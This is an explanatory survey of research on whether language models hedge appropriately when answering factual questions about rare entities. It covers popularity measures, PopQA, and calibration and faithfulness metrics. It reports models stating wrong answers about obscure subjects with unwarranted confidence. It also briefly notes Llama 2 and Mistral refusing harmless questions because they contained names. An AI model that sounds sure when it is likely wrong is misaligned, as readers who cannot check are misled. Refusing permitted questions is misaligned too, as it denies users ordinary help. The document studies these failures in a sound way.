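# Hedging and assertiveness in language models' answers about rare entities

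## What is a hedge, and what makes an entity rare?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by predicting one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people use them to look up facts. Their answers are more often right about subjects that thousands of web pages discuss than about people, places and works that few pages mention. A reader who cannot check an answer has to judge it mostly by its wording.

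Take the question "In what city was this person born?" and ask it about two people, the poet Dante and the Bosnian actor Zijah Sokolović. A model can word its reply in at least three ways (these replies are made up for illustration):

| | Dante | Zijah Sokolović |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | "Dante was born in Florence." | "Zijah Sokolović was born in Sarajevo." |
| With a hedge | "I think Dante was born in Florence." | "I think he was born in Sarajevo, but I'm not sure." |
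| Declining | "I don't know where Dante was born." | "I don't know where he was born." |

Both cities are correct. But the sentences would read just as well with "Mostar" in place of "Sarajevo", and a reader who doesn't know the answer would get no warning from the unhedged version.

A **hedge** is a word or phrase, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. A **booster**, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", raises that commitment. An **unhedged answer** is any answer without a hedge, whether it is a flat statement or includes a booster, as in "He was definitely born in Sarajevo." **Abstention** means declining to give any answer. "I'm not sure" on its own is an abstention, but "I'm not sure, possibly Sarajevo" is a hedged answer because it names a city.

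For Dante, only an unhedged answer is much use. The choice is harder for Sokolović. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes it as a trade-off: a model that abstains whenever it is in doubt withholds many correct answers, while one that never hedges or abstains presents its errors as facts. The paper proposes hedged answers instead, provided that the hedges reflect the model's actual uncertainty about each answer.

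### Hedges and their relatives

The word "hedge" in this sense comes from the linguist George Lakoff, who used it in the 1970s for expressions that make membership in a category less strict, as in "a penguin is sort of a bird". Later linguists used the term more broadly, and *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) organized their categories for use with language models.

Among expressions that weaken a claim, approximators such as "about" and "somewhat" make its content less precise. Plausibility shields such as "I think" and "I believe" lower the speaker's commitment to the claim without changing its content. Some linguists, including Ellen Prince, count shields as hedges, and others don't. Shields are the relevant type for questions like the one about Sokolović, because approximators don't apply to an answer like "Sarajevo". Zhou and colleagues left approximators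 out of their fifty test phrases for this reason. The distinction is less clear with dates and quantities, because "around 1950" can express doubt or just be a rounded number.

Boosters strengthen a claim, and the standard account of them is Ken Hyland's. Factive verbs such as "know" and "realize" also strengthen a claim, but they do so by taking its truth for granted. "I know it's Sarajevo" does this, whereas "I'm certain it's Sarajevo" asserts certainty. This is why "He realizes that Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong in a way that "He believes that Madrid is the capital of France" does not. Evidentials indicate where information came from, and they can strengthen or weaken a claim. "According to Wikipedia" adds support to an answer, while "I heard" takes some away.

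A hedge does not always express doubt. An editor who writes "you might want to check this date" is often quite sure that the date is wrong and is being polite. Scientists write "these results suggest" out of convention, even where the evidence is strong. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, a study of software that finds hedges in text, note that such expressions depend on context and that their presence in a sentence does not establish uncertainty. In their opening example, a doctor says, "I think you need surgery immediately!" They take "I think" as a sign of an uncertain diagnosis, but it could as easily be tact. Their list of hedge phrases includes "clearly", which looks like a booster, because writers on Wikipedia use it to strengthen unsupported claims. On Wikipedia sentences that linguists had labelled as certain or uncertain, their best system reached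 an F1 score of about 70 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are uncertain with the share of uncertain sentences that the system flags).

The same caution applies to text from a model. Zhou and colleagues found that, in a widely used training dataset, expressions of uncertainty are associated with answers on question-answering websites, and expressions of certainty with questions. A model's "I think" may therefore reflect only how people write on forums, not whether this particular answer is likely to be wrong.

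### Estimating how rare an entity is

A **rare entity** is a person, place, work or other named thing that is seldom mentioned in a model's training text. Researchers also call such entities obscure or long-tail. The "tail" is the part of a frequency curve containing the many names that are hardly mentioned, after the few that account for a large share of all mentions.

The definition refers to a number that outsiders usually cannot obtain. Most developers keep their training text private. Where the text is public, counting is still laborious, because a name is not yet an entity ("us" may be a pronoun or the United States). Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to link names to entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. Researchers therefore fall back on **popularity**,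 a public figure that they expect to rise and fall with the hidden count. Three versions are common:

| Measure | What it counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia article | Tracks what people read, not what they write |
| Sitelinks | Language editions of Wikipedia that cover the entity, as listed in the database Wikidata | Ignores how much text each edition devotes to it |
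| Co-occurrence | Documents that mention both the entity in the question and the answer | Requires the correct answer in advance |

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared entities' page views with how often the entities appear in the OLMo models' training text. They could count appearances directly because the complete text, about 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), is available. From 5,000 random entities of each of five types, they kept the 200 that appear least often and the 200 that appear most often. Across all the entities they kept, the rank correlation between page views and training counts was about 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the rarest 200 of each type, it averaged only 0.10, and it was practically zero for people and places.

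Part of this contrast arises because the sample leaves out the middle of the range, so the overall figure mostly reflects how easy it is to tell the top from the bottom. Within a narrow band of low counts, a little noise can also change the order. For research on obscurity, page views still separate famous entities from obscure ones quite well but are a poor guide to which of two obscure actors appears more often in the training text.

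Other checks give mixed results. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared 22 models, using the probability each model assigns to an entity's name as a sign of familiarity. This probability had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports much weaker agreement, 0.35, between page views and mentions in a set of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Sitelinks may be weaker still as a predictor of what models know. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), whether models recognised an entity correlated at 0.50 with sitelinks and 0.77 with page views. Sitelinks added nothing once page views were included, but the page-view figure is based on only 78 questions. Two studies of "rare entities" that use different measures may therefore cover somewhat different sets of entities.

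Co-occurrence tends to predict correct answers best. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared it with sitelinks for the question's entity and for the answer, holding the other two measures constant each time, and concluded that co-occurrence had the strongest link to accuracy. On questions about film directors, though, the film's own sitelinks did slightly better for two of the models, ChatGPT and Qwen2.5-7B. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise found that the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked performance more closely than page views did. However, co-occurrence is hard to use as a warning sign, because measuring it requires knowing the correct answer. Someone who asks where Sokolović was born can look up his page views, but cannot count the documents that mention him together with a city they don't yet know.

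Co-occurrence does better because it measures how rare a fact is, rather than how rare the entity is. Many pages mention the famous band Oasis, but far fewer mention that it played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Similarly, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that models do worse on the founding years of towns than the towns' prominence would predict, because the year typically sits in one "History" section while the town's name appears all over the web in connection with weather, sport and transport. Conversely, the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is obscure, but a model can guess from its name that its capital is Marseille. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the question's entity and the answer appear together in fewer than five documents, counts of either one alone no longer correlate with accuracy. An entity's fame may therefore not be enough to tell whether a model has good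 reason to hedge.

### Closed-book questions and PopQA

Most of the research uses **closed-book questions**, which the model must answer from its training alone, without a search engine or any supplied document. This set-up is somewhat artificial, because many chatbots can now search the web, but it isolates what the model learned. When a model uses search, an error may come from a bad document instead.

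Sokolović is an example. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 where he was born, and it correctly answered Sarajevo. When they added a passage found by an automatic search, which was about Ali Sokol, a lung specialist from Orahovac, the model answered Orahovac instead. Over the whole question set, adding a retrieved passage made a correct answer wrong for 10% of the questions and a wrong answer correct for 17%.

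That question set is PopQA, which many later studies also use. Mallen and colleagues built its 14,267 questions from facts sampled from Wikidata. Each fact is a triple (subject, relationship, object), and the triples cover 16 relationships, such as place of birth, occupation, author, director and capital. A hand-written template turns each triple into a question, so that "In what city was [subj] born?" becomes a question about Sokolović. Each question comes with the monthly page views of its subject's Wikipedia article. Mallen and colleagues sampled popular subjects more heavily because a random draw would have consisted almost entirely of obscure ones. PopQA therefore includes both famous and obscure subjects, but not in their real-world proportions. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) was still using it in October 2026, splitting the questions into four equal groups by page views.

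PopQA's original scoring rule marks an answer as correct if any part of it matches an accepted answer, so plain accuracy doesn't measure how answers are worded. "Sarajevo" and "I think Sarajevo, but I'm not sure" get the same mark, and an abstention is marked the same as a wrong city. PopQA's templates also produce ambiguous questions. "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the city in South Dakota, but GPT-3 placed Pierre in France. A hedge on such a question might come from doubt about which Pierre is meant, a problem that can arise when an obscure entity shares its name with a better-known one.

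### Accuracy falls with popularity

Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues found independently in 2022 that language models answer questions about rare entities less accurately. Kandpal and colleagues used TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and counted how many documents in real training text mentioned both a question's entity and its answer. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), got 25% right when about ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when about ten thousand did. On a similar question set, people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

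To test whether the relationship was causal, they trained a smaller model twice on the same web text, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many such documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, where the first model was already poor. The second model was trained on about 30% less text overall, so some of the drop may reflect general weakness, but the experiment is still much stronger evidence than a correlation.

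On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered about 35% of all questions correctly and 19% of the 4,000 least popular. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Accuracy on questions like "In what country is…?" was high regardless of the subject's popularity, apparently because models can guess a country from the sound of a name.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap remains. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from recalling it, which earlier work had lumped together. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing piece when given the original text leading up to it. It *recalls* the fact if it also answers ordinary questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (where Oasis first played, and who first played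 there). Google's Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% from the least-viewed. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed that gap from 21 points to 12.5. These figures are not comparable with the PopQA ones, since the recall test is stricter and every fact comes from a page that Wikipedia considers worth having. They do indicate that when a strong model gets an obscure subject wrong, it has often stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

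The link between popularity and accuracy is a tendency, and it is looser than the averages suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the small open model LLaMA-3-8B correctly recalled 5% of facts about the least popular subjects and 52% of facts about the most popular, so it still got nearly half of the latter wrong. In *Let the Gate Decide*, a Qwen model's accuracy on PopQA was lowest in the second of the four popularity groups rather than the rarest, an irregularity we would expect if page views rank obscure subjects badly.

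*Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured by how many statements Wikidata holds about them, and scored models on recall (the share of the reference facts that a model produced) and precision (the share of what it produced that was correct). For DeepSeek V3.2, both rose with popularity. For GPT-5.4, recall rose from 0.34 for the least popular group to 0.47 for the most popular, but precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62, so its answers about obscure entities were less complete but slightly more accurate.

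## How is the fit between wording and accuracy measured?

Researchers ask a model many questions and score each answer twice, once for how sure it sounds and once for either whether it is correct or how sure the model is. They then compare the two scores. Each step involves choices that can change the result. Most of the methods come from research on hedging in general, but several of the studies use PopQA, and researchers can calculate any of these measures separately for famous and obscure subjects.

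### Asking the questions

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked models the same questions with two prompts. The first asked only for an answer of at most one sentence. The second also told the model to hedge if it was uncertain. Hedging is **unelicited** when the model does it unasked, as under the first prompt, and **elicited** when the prompt asks for it.

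Unelicited and elicited hedging should be reported separately, because an average would describe neither. Unelicited hedging is closer to what ordinary users see, since few of them ask a model to hedge. Elicited hedging shows what the model can do when asked. On PopQA, GPT-5-mini scored 0.57 without a request to hedge and 0.67 with one, on a scale where 0.5 means that wording separates right from wrong answers no better than chance. The prompt without the request may still understate how much a model hedges in ordinary chat, because its one-sentence limit leaves little room for "but I'm not sure about this".

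Researchers also elicit hedges in different ways. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) included a list of uncertainty phrases in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told models to use at most one such phrase per sentence. The hedges in these studies therefore partly reflect the researchers' choices.

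### Scoring how sure an answer sounds

**Decisiveness** is a score from 0 to 1 for how sure an answer sounds, judged from its wording alone. The term comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), which defines it as the probability that a reader would give to the claim being true, based only on the answer. Some earlier work recorded only whether an answer contained a hedge, so "almost certainly Sarajevo" and "at a wild guess, Sarajevo" would have counted the same.

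The most direct way to measure how confident an answer sounds is to ask people. Tao and colleagues had four models respond to 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are often about obscure subjects, with sentences at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to refusal. Crowd workers rated how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each, and were told to ignore whether the sentence was true. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" received 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. These raters heard a flat statement as somewhat less than fully certain. One about where two people first met received between 70 and 85, while a sentence beginning "I'm positive that" received between 85 and 95.

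Readers probably disagree more than Tao and colleagues measured, because the instructions included sample ratings, such as 60 for an "I believe" sentence, and the researchers discarded ratings far from the average of the workers they considered most reliable. They kept 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences had the three valid ratings needed for the final test set. They write that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple", and suggest that a range might represent such a phrase better than an average.

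Because human ratings are slow to collect, most studies use a substitute. The simplest is a list of phrases with a numerical value for each. Duan and colleagues compiled a list of 115 phrases from earlier psychology research, with each value based on an average of 336 human ratings. "I think" has a value of 0.63 and "very likely" 0.853. If an answer contains several phrases, they average the values, so "I think it's very likely Sarajevo" scores 0.74. A flat statement contains no listed phrase, so the formula gives it no score unless the researcher adds a rule. A list also ignores context. According to psychology research summarized in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious.

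A second substitute is a language-model judge, which reads the whole answer and returns a score. Yona and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini Ultra, with a few scored examples in its prompt. They checked it by inserting hedges into 100 answers, and its scores generally agreed with a survey of how people read those phrases. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, labelled 100 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5's scores. This test was fairly easy because the labels followed published probabilities for common phrases, and the answers came from a model they had trained to use phrases from the same source.

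The third option is a small classifier trained for the purpose. The one Tao and colleagues built was typically off by about 7 points out of 100 on their test sentences, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 judge prompt. (These figures are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.) The classifier costs almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT-5 judge costs about three dollars for one pass through SimpleQA.

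The comparison favours the classifier, however, because its training ratings came from the same survey as the test ratings. The judge prompt also assigns abstentions a placeholder decisiveness of 1, while the survey instructions required a 0. Only 11 of the test sentences are outright refusals, but because errors are squared, these 100-point gaps could account for up to a quarter of GPT-5's mean squared error.

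Scores from different methods are not interchangeable. An example in the 2024 judge prompt gives an "I think" answer a decisiveness of 0.8, compared with 0.63 on the word list. If two studies report different levels of decisiveness for a model, the first thing to check is whether they scored the wording the same way.

### Do models read hedges as people do?

A language-model judge is only a good substitute for human readers if it interprets hedges as they do. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* by giving 94 people and ten models sentences like "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asking how probable Sonia thought the event was. Seven of the models came closer to the most common human readings than individual people did on average. Their readings also varied less than people's, so a model's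 score doesn't reflect the disagreement among readers.

The models did worse when they could tell whether the statement was true. On average, the six best models rated the same phrases 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. A judge with this bias would give a lower decisiveness score to errors it recognised, which would make the wording seem more informative than it is. Since a judge presumably recognises more errors about famous subjects than about obscure ones, this bias could distort a comparison between the two groups.

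Newer models have been closer to human readings in some respects but not all. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave eleven probability phrases to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people but generally assigned them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was again for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People tend to split between readings near zero and near 50%.

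Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, the average error from answering 50 every time, so very small models are risky to use as judges. Each phrase was presented on its own, without a statement, so the results don't show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's confidence with the truth of the claim.

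Another approach is to score phrases by how accurate the answers containing them tend to be, instead of by how the phrases sound. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human word list scored GPT-4o's wrong answers higher than its right ones more often than not. Duan and colleagues therefore fitted new values to each model's record of right and wrong answers. For GPT-4o on science questions, the value of "very likely" fell from 0.853 to 0.355, and that of "likely" fell from 0.655 to zero. Three phrases received exactly the same fitted value, which suggests that some of the values were based on little data.

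Fitted values could help software select which answers to check. They don't measure whether a reader gets a warning, because someone who sees "very likely" will still take it to mean about 85%.

### Correctness and intrinsic confidence

The second number can measure whether the answer is correct. Tao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each response with the accepted answers and mark it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedge doesn't change the mark, just as it didn't under PopQA's original scoring rule. **Linguistic calibration** is the match between the confidence an answer's wording conveys and the chance that the answer is correct.

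The other is **intrinsic confidence**, which is how sure the model is by its own behaviour. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues generated 20 additional answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original:

C = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ additional answers)

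Suppose a model answers "Sarajevo", and 7 of the 20 additional answers name a different city. Its intrinsic confidence is then 1 − 7/20, or 0.65. An additional answer of "in Bosnia" would count in favour of Sarajevo, because the two answers don't contradict each other. The researchers used a model to detect contradictions, and on 100 examples the resulting scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels.

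Intrinsic confidence measures how consistent a model's answers are, which may or may not correspond to how accurate they are. A model that wrongly answers "Mostar" every time still has an intrinsic confidence of 1.

Liu and Cohan assign each phrase a value by averaging the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences in which it uses that phrase. They treat the absence of a hedge as one more phrase. This method allows for a model that uses "perhaps" unusually but consistently. In their tests, however, the value of a phrase still shifted from one set of questions to another.

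### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is **expected calibration error**, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by decisiveness. Within each bin, they take the difference between the average decisiveness and the share of answers that are correct. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − decisivenessₘ|

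Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. A perfect ECE is 0, which means that answers that sound 70% sure are right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other level.

**Discrimination** is how well a signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers usually measure it with **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

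A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose that two models each answer the same ten questions about where obscure actors were born, and that each gets six right (the figures are invented):

| | Wording | Decisiveness | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | "I think he was born in…" | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Model B | "He was born in…" | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | "It might have been…" | 0.3 | 5 | 1 |

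Model A's ten answers all sound 60% sure, and six of them are right, so its ECE is 0. Because the answers all sound equally sure, every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, and its AUROC is 0.5. A reader can tell from the "I think" that some caution is in order, but not which four answers are wrong.

Model B's flat statements sound 90% sure and are always right, while its hedged answers sound 30% sure and are right 20% of the time. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.1, slightly worse than Model A's. Pairing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer sounds surer in 20 pairs and the other 4 are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. Model B is less well calibrated than Model A but much more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

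Yona and colleagues (2026) simulate what different AUROC values mean in practice. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Their simulated model is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the answers it still gives are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reach that error rate. With an AUROC of 0.85, it has to withhold about 28%.

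AUROC has its own limitation, because it considers only the order of the scores. If every right answer scored 0.91 and every wrong one 0.90, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but no reader would notice the difference.

### Faithfulness and cMFG

**Faithfulness** is the match between an answer's decisiveness, D, and the model's intrinsic confidence, C:

F = 1 − |D − C|

F is 1 minus the gap between an answer's decisiveness and the model's intrinsic confidence in it. If an answer makes several claims, the gap is averaged over them. For example, if a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.65 in the answer "Sarajevo", a booster that raises decisiveness to 1 gives an F of 0.65, while "I think", with a decisiveness of 0.63, gives 0.98. F also falls if a model hedges an answer that it gives every time. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a model that names Mostar in every sample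 with full certainty gets a perfect score of 1 even if Mostar is wrong.

A plain average of F over many answers can be misleading. If a model always sounds certain, D is always 1 and F equals C. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 would then score 0.8 without ever hedging. To correct for this, the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues introduced **cMFG**, short for conditional mean faithful generation. The researcher sorts the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), averages F within each bin, and then averages the ten results. Each bin therefore has equal weight, however many answers it contains.

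For a model that always sounds certain, F still equals C. If its confidence is spread evenly within each bin, the ten bin averages are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and their mean is 0.5.

The cMFG score for wording unrelated to confidence depends on how the model hedges, though both the 2024 paper and Eikema and colleagues treat it as 0.5. The score is 0.5 if the model always sounds certain, or switches at random between full certainty and none. If the model attaches the same half-sure hedge to every answer, D is always 0.5, the average gap between D and C is 0.25, and cMFG is 0.75. If D is drawn evenly at random from 0 to 1, the average gap is one third and the score is about 0.67.

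A score of 0.7 does not by itself show that a model hedges more when it is less confident. That also requires checking whether decisiveness rises with confidence, as Yona and colleagues did by plotting one against the other. Another drawback of the equal weighting is that a bin with only a handful of answers still determines a tenth of the score.

### What happens to abstentions

An abstention such as "I don't know" makes no claim, so it has no obvious decisiveness or correctness. The 2024 paper leaves abstentions out of all its scores. They made up about 1% of responses to the plain prompt and 10% when the prompt asked for hedges, so the scores for the two prompts cover somewhat different sets of questions. Tao and colleagues leave abstentions out of ECE but include them in AUROC with a confidence of 0.

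Whether abstentions are counted can greatly change AUROC. Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 questions and answers the other 50 with equally firm statements, of which 30 are right. Its accuracy is 30% overall and 60% on the questions it attempted. If we leave out the abstentions, every answer is equally decisive and AUROC is 0.5. If we count them as incorrect responses with a decisiveness of 0, there are 70 incorrect responses, and each correct answer outscores 50 of them and ties with 20. AUROC rises to 0.86, even though the model never hedged.

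The figure that includes abstentions credits the model for abstaining when it should, which helps the reader, but it doesn't show that the wording of the model's answers warns of possible errors. The choice of whether to include abstentions matters more in research on obscure subjects. If a model abstains mainly on those subjects, excluding abstentions removes many of the cases where it did warn the reader and leaves only the obscure questions it attempted.

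## Do models hedge more when the subject is obscure?

When prompted to flag their doubts, most models do so more often for obscure subjects than for famous ones. But errors tend to increase more than flags do, so unflagged answers about obscure subjects are less reliable than those about famous ones. There is much less evidence about unprompted hedging.

### Celebrities, their parents and the word "uncertain"

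Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* They took pairs of a celebrity and one of the celebrity's parents, and turned each pair into two questions. One asks who the celebrity's parent is ("Who is A's mother?"), so its subject is famous. The other asks for a child of the parent ("Name a child of B"), so its subject is usually obscure. There are 1,513 questions of each kind. The researchers used a fifth of them to tune one of their measures and scored the rest.

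ChatGPT and GPT-Instruct, two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation, were prompted to answer both sets in a few words and then add "certain" if sure of the answer or "uncertain" if not. This makes "uncertain" an elicited hedge and "certain" a booster.

ChatGPT hedged more when the subject was obscure. It added "uncertain" to 22.9% of its answers about celebrities and 56.3% of its answers about their parents. Its accuracy fell from 57.8% for the celebrities to 13.2% for the parents.

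The published figures are also enough to calculate how often answers with each word were wrong, which the paper doesn't do. On the celebrity questions, 77.1% of ChatGPT's answers came with "certain", and 28.7% of all its answers were both "certain" and wrong, so 37% of its "certain" answers were wrong (28.7 ÷ 77.1). On the parent questions, 43.7% of its answers came with "certain" and 31.2% of all its answers were both "certain" and wrong, so 71% of its "certain" answers were wrong. The same division gives the other rows below.

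| | ChatGPT, celebrities | ChatGPT, parents | GPT-Instruct, celebrities | GPT-Instruct, parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57.8% | 13.2% | 54.8% | 15.4% |
| Answers with "uncertain" | 22.9% | 56.3% | 36.4% | 60.2% |
| "Certain" answers that were wrong | 37% | 71% | 35% | 65% |
| "Uncertain" answers that were right | 41% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

"Uncertain" was a more reliable sign of error when the subject was obscure. ChatGPT was still right 41% of the time when it used the word about a celebrity, but only about nine of its roughly 680 "uncertain" answers about obscure parents were right. "Certain" became less reliable: it was a weak assurance of accuracy for celebrities and was misleading for obscure parents.

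ChatGPT's confidence labels separated right answers from wrong ones better on obscure subjects, as measured by AUROC. On the parent questions, it marked 64% of its wrong answers and 6% of its right answers "uncertain", compared with 32% and 16% on the celebrity questions. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers marked "certain" and the share of wrong answers marked "uncertain". It was 0.58 on the celebrity questions and 0.79 on the parent questions for ChatGPT, and 0.63 and 0.80 for GPT-Instruct.

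"Certain" is still less trustworthy when the subject is obscure, because ChatGPT is right much less often. Without that word, the odds that an answer is right are about 1.37 to 1 for a celebrity and 0.15 to 1 for a parent, about nine times worse. "Certain" multiplies the odds by about 1.2 for the celebrity and 2.6 for the parent, so it is more informative for the parent. The odds become 1.69 to 1 (63% right) for the celebrity and 0.40 to 1 (29% right) for the parent.

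ChatGPT said "uncertain" on 56% of the parent questions. To keep "certain" as reliable as it was on celebrities, it would have needed to say "uncertain" on about 80%, with all the extra hedges falling on wrong answers. A rising rate of hedging is therefore weak evidence that readers are getting enough warning.

Ni and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that models perceive the limits of their knowledge better on less common questions. They measured the share of answers where the model said "certain" and was right or said "uncertain" and was wrong, which rose from 62.0% to 68.0% for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had said "uncertain" every time, it would have scored 86.8% on the parent questions, because it got 86.8% of them wrong. The AUROC figures support their conclusion better than their own measure does.

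They also estimated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of its answer. They counted an answer as confident if its average probability passed a cut-off chosen on the questions they had set aside. By this standard, 39% of ChatGPT's answers about celebrities and 93% of its answers about parents fell below the cut-off. The probabilities thus shifted more with obscurity than the wording did. However, about 70% of the right answers about parents also fell below the cut-off. Even among the confident answers, the share that were wrong rose from 22% for celebrities to 39% for parents.

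### Is it obscurity or the direction of the question?

The two sets differ in more than the fame of their subjects. Ni and colleagues took the pairs from Berglund and colleagues' work on the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model that can name a celebrity's mother may not be able to name the celebrity when given the mother, even if the mother is well known.

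Both sets also contain the same facts, so a given parent and child appear together in the same number of documents whichever of them the question names. Accuracy still fell by more than 40 points. The drop must come from which person the question starts with, but the data can't separate the effect of the obscure name from that of the reversed relationship. The extra hedging has the same two possible causes.

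The popularity of the answer changes along with that of the subject. A question about a celebrity's obscure parent has a famous name as its answer, while a question about the celebrity has an obscure one. The 2025 paper by Ni and colleagues has a similar problem, since its film questions have the best-known subjects and the least-known answers, and its basketball questions have the reverse.

The scoring may make the parent questions look harder than they are. An answer counts as correct if it contains the name in the answer key, so if the key lists only the celebrity, correctly naming the celebrity's brother or sister counts as an error.

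The prompt also forced the model to choose between two labels, with no option in between. A model that chooses "uncertain" under that constraint might still write "B's daughter is…" in an ordinary chat. Both models are from the GPT-3.5 generation. The researchers had planned to include Llama 2 and Mistral, but dropped them from this part because those models often refused to answer questions that contained names.

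### "Unsure" in place of an answer

In *Head-to-Tail*, a larger study, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the subject while keeping the direction of the question the same. They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general topics, and put them to 16 models. They asked the models to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if they didn't know. The prompt included two example questions, one about the capital of China and one about the capital of Wernythedia, an invented country, for which the example answer was "unsure".

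This is abstention rather than hedging, but it still shows whether models express more doubt when the subject is obscure.

To form the popularity groups, the researchers ranked the entities of each type by a measure such as the number of votes a film had received. The most popular entities, which together account for a third of the total, are the head, those that account for the next third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. Among films and other titles on IMDb, the head contains 767 and the tail about 7.5 million. The researchers then drew the same number of questions from each group.

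| | Right | Wrong | "Unsure" or empty | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 86% |
| Vicuna-13B, head | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 80% |
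| Vicuna-13B, torso | 8.8% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 88% |
| Vicuna-13B, tail | 4.7% | 70.0% | 25.3% | 94% |

The last column follows from the two before it. It counts only the questions that the model tried to answer.

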